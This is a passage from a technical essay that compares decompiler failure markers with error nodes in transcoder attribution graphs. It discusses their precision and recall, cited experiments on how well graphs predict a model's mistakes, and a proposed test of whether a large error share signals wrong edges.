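The precision is 20/50, or 0.4, which needs to be compared with the base rate, the share of all edges that fail. The base rate is 40/200, or 0.2, so a flagged edge is twice as likely to fail as an edge picked at random. The recall is 20/40, or 0.5, so half of the failing edges carry no warning. Among the unflagged edges, 13% still fail, which is somewhat below the base rate.

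This warning would still save work. Testing only the flagged edges would find 20 failures in 50 experiments, while testing edges at random would take about 100 to find as many.

The researcher can also change the threshold. At 15% instead of 30%, the warning might flag 100 edges and catch 30 of the 40 failures. Recall would rise to 0.75 and precision would fall to 0.3. The researcher could even flag every edge whose target has any error input. Nearly every feature does, so recall would be close to 1 and precision close to the base rate, which is no better than having no warning.

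### Incomplete explanations and false ones

Both numbers depend on what counts as wrong. An explanation can be incomplete, or it can contain a false statement. Inline assembly in decompiled code is hard to read but complete and correct, so an analyst looking for false statements should count it as a false alarm. A path that ends in `halt_baddata()` is incomplete. A jump table that Ghidra prints as a function call is both incomplete and false, because the output omits the cases and shows a call that the program doesn't make.

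Error nodes have excellent recall for missing pieces because they capture everything the transcoder misses in an MLP output. But they don't show whether the edges between features are right. A graph could have accurate edges but poor coverage, or the reverse. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* draws the same distinction. It uses interventions to test whether individual edge weights are accurate, and the completeness and replacement scores to measure how much of the computation the features cover.

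Nobody has measured the precision or recall of decompiler markers, because the studies that tested decompilers did not record which of the wrong functions carried a warning. Low precision is hard to avoid, though, when errors are rare. In the largest of those tests, about 1.2% of the Ghidra functions that could be fully analysed were wrong. If 10% of all the fully analysable functions carried a marker (an invented figure), precision could not exceed 12%, even if every wrong function had one.

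A warning's precision also depends on the size of the region it flags. When Hex-Rays prints `call analysis failed` because the argument counts do not add up, at least one function type is almost certainly wrong. The message therefore has high precision as a warning about all the functions involved, but it may have much lower precision for the instruction at the printed address, because the faulty type can belong to an earlier call. Similarly, a large error node at one token may reflect something unusual about a much earlier token, and the graph does not show which token.

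### The two signals side by side

| | Failure marker | Error node | Consequence for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Only where the decompiler detects a problem | At every layer and token, so 720 times for 36 layers and 20 tokens | The presence of a marker is informative, but only the size or influence of an error node is |
| Who sets the threshold | The decompiler's developers and the user's settings | The reader | A reader can rank error nodes, but has no standard cutoff for a bad one |
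| What it identifies | Usually an instruction, often with a cause | A layer and a token | A marker often suggests the next step, while a trace stops at an error node |
| How long it applies | Inline assembly is correct for every input to the program | An error term is a constant for one prompt | Work on a marker pays off permanently, while a new prompt brings new errors |
| What it is based on | The decompiler's own rules, without the original source | A comparison with the model's true activations | A decompiler can miss a mistake entirely, while the size of a reconstruction error is known exactly |
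| What it misses | Any wrong guess that fits the rest of the function | Attention, inactive features, wrong labels and unfaithful features | Neither signal makes the unmarked parts safe |

The first row is the main reason the analogy between markers and error nodes is loose. Many decompiled functions have no markers, so an analyst learns something from whether a function has any. Almost every graph has error nodes before pruning, so its reader has to decide whether an error that supplies, say, 25% of a feature's input is bad, which depends on what is normal for that layer, model and transcoder.

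Error nodes have an advantage in the fifth row because a researcher can calculate the exact size of each one and estimate how strongly it affects the output. A decompiler's marker usually doesn't show how much is missing. For example, the comment about a lost jump table looks the same whether the table had four cases or four hundred.

### Why a large error need not mean a wrong edge

A large error node may be a poor reason to distrust the edges near it. An edge is a prediction about change, and the size of an error at one moment may not indicate how the error changes.

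Let $y$ be an MLP's true output, $\hat y$ the reconstruction and $e$ the error term. If a researcher removes an earlier feature, the true output changes by

$$\Delta y = \Delta \hat y + \Delta e.$$

The attribution graph treats the error term as a constant, which sets $\Delta e$ to zero. Its prediction is therefore wrong to the extent that the error changes, regardless of the error's original size.

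Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, the true output and the reconstruction are both 10, so there is no error. Removing a feature lowers the true output to 6 but the reconstruction only to 9. The graph predicts a drop of 1 when the actual drop is 4, and no error node marks the problem. In the second case, the true output is 10 and the reconstruction is 7, so the error is 3. Removing the feature lowers the true output to 6 and the reconstruction to 3. The error is still 3, and the predicted drop of 4 is exactly right despite the large error node.

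The size of an error is still plausibly related to how much it changes. A transcoder that lacks the features for a piece of text will probably get both the output and its response to changes wrong. An error node can also determine whether a later feature is above its threshold. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the relation is.

Li's measurements on SAEs show that changes in the error term matter. In one experiment, Li removed a feature and predicted the effect two layers later. Predicting through the SAE features at the layer in between gave a relative error of 0.884, where predicting no change would score 1. Using the whole change in the residual stream instead gave 0.053. The first method leaves out the change in the middle layer's reconstruction error, so Li recommends staying in the residual stream until the last layer.

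The size of the reconstruction error was much less informative in the same study. Among the five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the pair on Pythia-160M left 6–7% of the variance unexplained, roughly half as much as most of the others, but its standard graph had a median prediction error of 0.774, in the middle of the range for all five (0.739 to 0.803). A pair of ReLU SAEs left more variance unexplained than any of the five, about 17% and 22% at its two layers, but had a prediction error of only 0.075.

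The ReLU result is not a fair test, because ReLU SAEs have no fixed number of active features and so avoid the jumps that cause most of the error in the other SAEs. The comparison also covers six pairs of dictionaries, not individual edges in a graph. Still, it shows that the accuracy of a graph's predictions can depend mainly on something other than the amount of unexplained variance.

### A warning with measured recall

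Li also tested a warning based on a feature's margin, which is how far its score must move before the SAE switches the feature on or off. If the margin is larger than the possible error in the predicted scores, the prediction of whether the feature will be on or off should hold.

This check accepted 59–87% of the predictions in a held-out test, and none of the accepted ones was wrong. It flagged the other 13–41%, with a recall of 1, but its precision could be low because many of the flagged predictions may have been right. The check needs extra calculations for each intervention, so a reader could not do it with only a finished graph.

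A small margin alone was a weaker signal. Li ranked the inactive features by how close they were to the cutoff and picked the closest ones, taking as many as became active after the intervention. On the main pair of SAEs, 43% of the picks were correct. Ranking features by margin and predicted change together raised this to 85%. The features ranked highest by predicted increase alone almost never became active.

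These results cover SAEs with a cutoff and only one kind of failure, a feature that unexpectedly turns on or off. But they show that researchers can measure how well a warning works inside an attribution graph, and that the best warning may be largely unrelated to error nodes.

### What the evidence on error share shows

Ameisen and colleagues say that their graph scores helped "to flag prompts our method performs poorly on". This is a sensible use, and the scores ought to flag the garbled password request. However, they are calculated from error nodes, so a low score means only that the graph is full of error nodes. To show that the scores predict wrong statements in a graph, researchers would have to compare them with an independent test.

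Independent tests found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence and the effect of removing it, but this is an average, and the correlation could vary widely between groups of features. It might be 0.9 for features with little error input and 0.4 for the rest, or 0.72 for both.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applied this removal test to an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. The mean correlation was 0.68 for the part of the network that processes the image. The paper reports results separately for different parts of the network, which shows that such a test can be split into groups, but it does not group results by amount of error.

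*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the reconstruction, with and without error nodes. Averaged over ten samples, the divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. The paper concludes that error nodes are necessary for a faithful graph. The experiment shows that the output depends heavily on what the features miss, but it doesn't show whether edges near large error nodes are wrong more often than other edges.

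No published study appears to break down intervention results by error share. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that features from transcoders and similar methods are usually evaluated indirectly, by checking whether a verbal label predicts a feature's activity or by changing the activations in the feature's direction and observing the effect on the output.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

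Two studies used attribution graphs to detect mistakes made by the model, not mistakes in the graphs themselves. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to solve problems step by step. The problems were logical expressions, arithmetic, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each step, the researchers built an attribution graph and reduced it to a list of numbers, such as the count of active features and the density of edges. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

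He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the same for code in *CodeCircuit*. They had Gemma 2 2B write short programs in three languages and built a graph for each line.

Both studies report AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. They also report how many correct steps the classifier flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

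| Task | Steps or lines that are wrong | AUROC from graphs | Best AUROC from other methods | Correct steps flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Arithmetic (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| Word problems (Zhao and colleagues) | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |
| Python (He and colleagues) | 18.4% | 79.9% | 51.4% | 78% |
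| Java (He and colleagues) | 38.3% | 68.1% | 57.5% | 80% |
| C++ (He and colleagues) | 33.2% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 81% |

The graphs clearly contain information about the model's mistakes, but the classifier is less impressive as a practical warning because mistakes are rare. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. At 95% recall, the classifier would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, for a precision of 3%. That is two and a half times the base rate, and the classifier did best on arithmetic. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall.

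Error nodes were among the inputs in both studies. The main text of Zhao and colleagues describes the nodes as tokens, features and outputs, but their appendix also lists the number of error nodes left after pruning and their total and mean influence. He and colleagues use the same three quantities. They also define a ratio that compares the edges leaving error nodes with the edges leaving features:

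$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|},$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$. They expect a high ratio to go with fragile logic.

Neither study shows how much the error nodes contributed. Zhao and colleagues retrained their arithmetic classifier without each of three groups of inputs in turn. Removing the group that includes the influence of error nodes lowered AUROC the most, from 92.5% to 88.3%. But that group also contains the strength of feature activations and the number of features at each layer, so the drop could come entirely from those. The number of error nodes was in a different group. The study by He and colleagues doesn't report a separate result for error nodes either.

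In the code study, a classifier could also do fairly well by picking up on length, because of how the lines were labelled. Once a line violated the task's requirements, the judging model had to mark every later line as wrong too. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program, where the text so far is longer and the graph has more places for features and errors. This might help explain why AUROC rose from about 80% to almost 92% for longer Python programs. He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer internal activations. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of later steps by discarding everything after the first mistake.

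### Doubt about the model and doubt about the explanation

Even if error nodes were the best predictor in these studies, they would predict whether the model is wrong. A reader of an attribution graph wants to know whether the graph is wrong, and the graph and the model can each be wrong without the other.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model made a mistake and its graph apparently explained why. Asked to evaluate $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged this step. The graph had a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147, so the graph had correctly identified a cause of the mistake. Conversely, the model refused, presumably correctly, to write a password-stealing macro,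 but its graph could not explain the refusal.

He and colleagues treat the influence of error nodes as a stand-in for the language model's uncertainty, but an error term by definition also depends on the transcoder. Using a larger transcoder would probably reduce the influence of error nodes, but it would not change the language model's uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the nodes as information that passes straight through the model, but neither interpretation follows from how the nodes are calculated.

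The two kinds of doubt could still be related. Text unlike anything in the training data may cause both the model and the transcoder to fail, in which case error nodes would predict the model's mistakes without causing them. The poor transfer between tasks suggests any such relation is not simple. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on arithmetic reached only 57.0% on word problems, and one trained on word problems reached 45.8% on logic, slightly worse than guessing. If a large share of error were a general sign of mistakes and these classifiers relied on it, they should have transferred better.

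### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Ameisen and colleagues may already have most of the data, since they removed every feature in 20 graphs and recorded the effects on later features. The graphs also contain the share of each feature's input that comes from error nodes. A full version could work as follows:

1. Build graphs for several hundred prompts, including some unusual ones, and record the error share of every feature's input.
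2. Choose pairs of features that the graph connects through at least one other feature. Direct effects would pass the test almost automatically.
3. Remove the first feature in the original model and measure the change in the last one.
4. Count the prediction as a failure if the change has the wrong sign or differs from the prediction by more than a factor of two. The researchers should fix this rule in advance.
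5. Compare the failure rate for paths with little error input and paths with a lot of it, and calculate precision and recall for different thresholds.

The comparison should use paths that start and end at the same layers, because error is largest in the middle layers and predictions get worse over longer distances. It should also use predicted effects of similar size. If most of a feature's input comes from error nodes, the edges into it from other features will often be weak, and weak effects are harder to predict accurately. Without this control, error nodes could look like a good warning only because they tend to accompany weak edges.

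Removing random features of similar strength would provide a baseline, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* shows why one is needed. In its experiments, disrupting random features made the model's original answer disappear about as often as disrupting the features that supposedly represented it, so a test that counts any disappearance as a success would confirm almost any graph. Disrupting random features almost never steered the model to a particular new answer. On the one task where it sometimes did, it succeeded in 7.6% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the labelled features.

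Finally, the researchers should repeat the test without freezing attention. Some predictions would then fail because the model attends to different tokens, and error nodes cannot reveal this cause. The difference between the two runs would show how much these failures lower the error nodes' recall.

If the failure rate rose steeply with error share, readers could use error nodes much as analysts use markers, and the results would provide the missing threshold. If the rate stayed flat, a large error node would still show that the explanation is incomplete, but it would be no reason to distrust the edges next to it.

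The equivalent experiment for decompilers would be easier. Existing tools classify decompiled functions as right or wrong, and a script can find most markers with a text search. The script would have to save the markers before the tool prepares the code for recompilation, since this step can remove them.

### Does the unexplained part defeat the purpose?

Researchers disagree about how much error nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest, but report finding interesting mechanisms despite them. For example, when a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph shows one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the answer but had a smaller effect on the other path, as expected from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues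 use graphs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test on the model. A false edge leads to a failed experiment, so they can tolerate fairly poor warnings.

The study of error nodes in the verb-agreement circuit, by contrast, argues that black-box nodes undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits and often have considerable influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. Its experiment supports this, since removing the error nodes at one word almost destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb.

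Successful case studies can't settle this disagreement, because they don't show how often a graph with a given amount of error leads to a useful finding. Researchers choose which cases to publish, and Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on prompts where attention patterns were not central to the computation.

Gaps matter more for claims that something is absent than for claims that something is present. The basketball experiment supports the claim that two paths contribute to the answer, even if a third path runs through the error nodes, but the graph cannot show that there is no third path. Similarly, a malware analyst can establish from the readable part of a function that it contacts a server, even if a jump table is missing. The analyst has to recover the missing cases before establishing that the function never deletes files.
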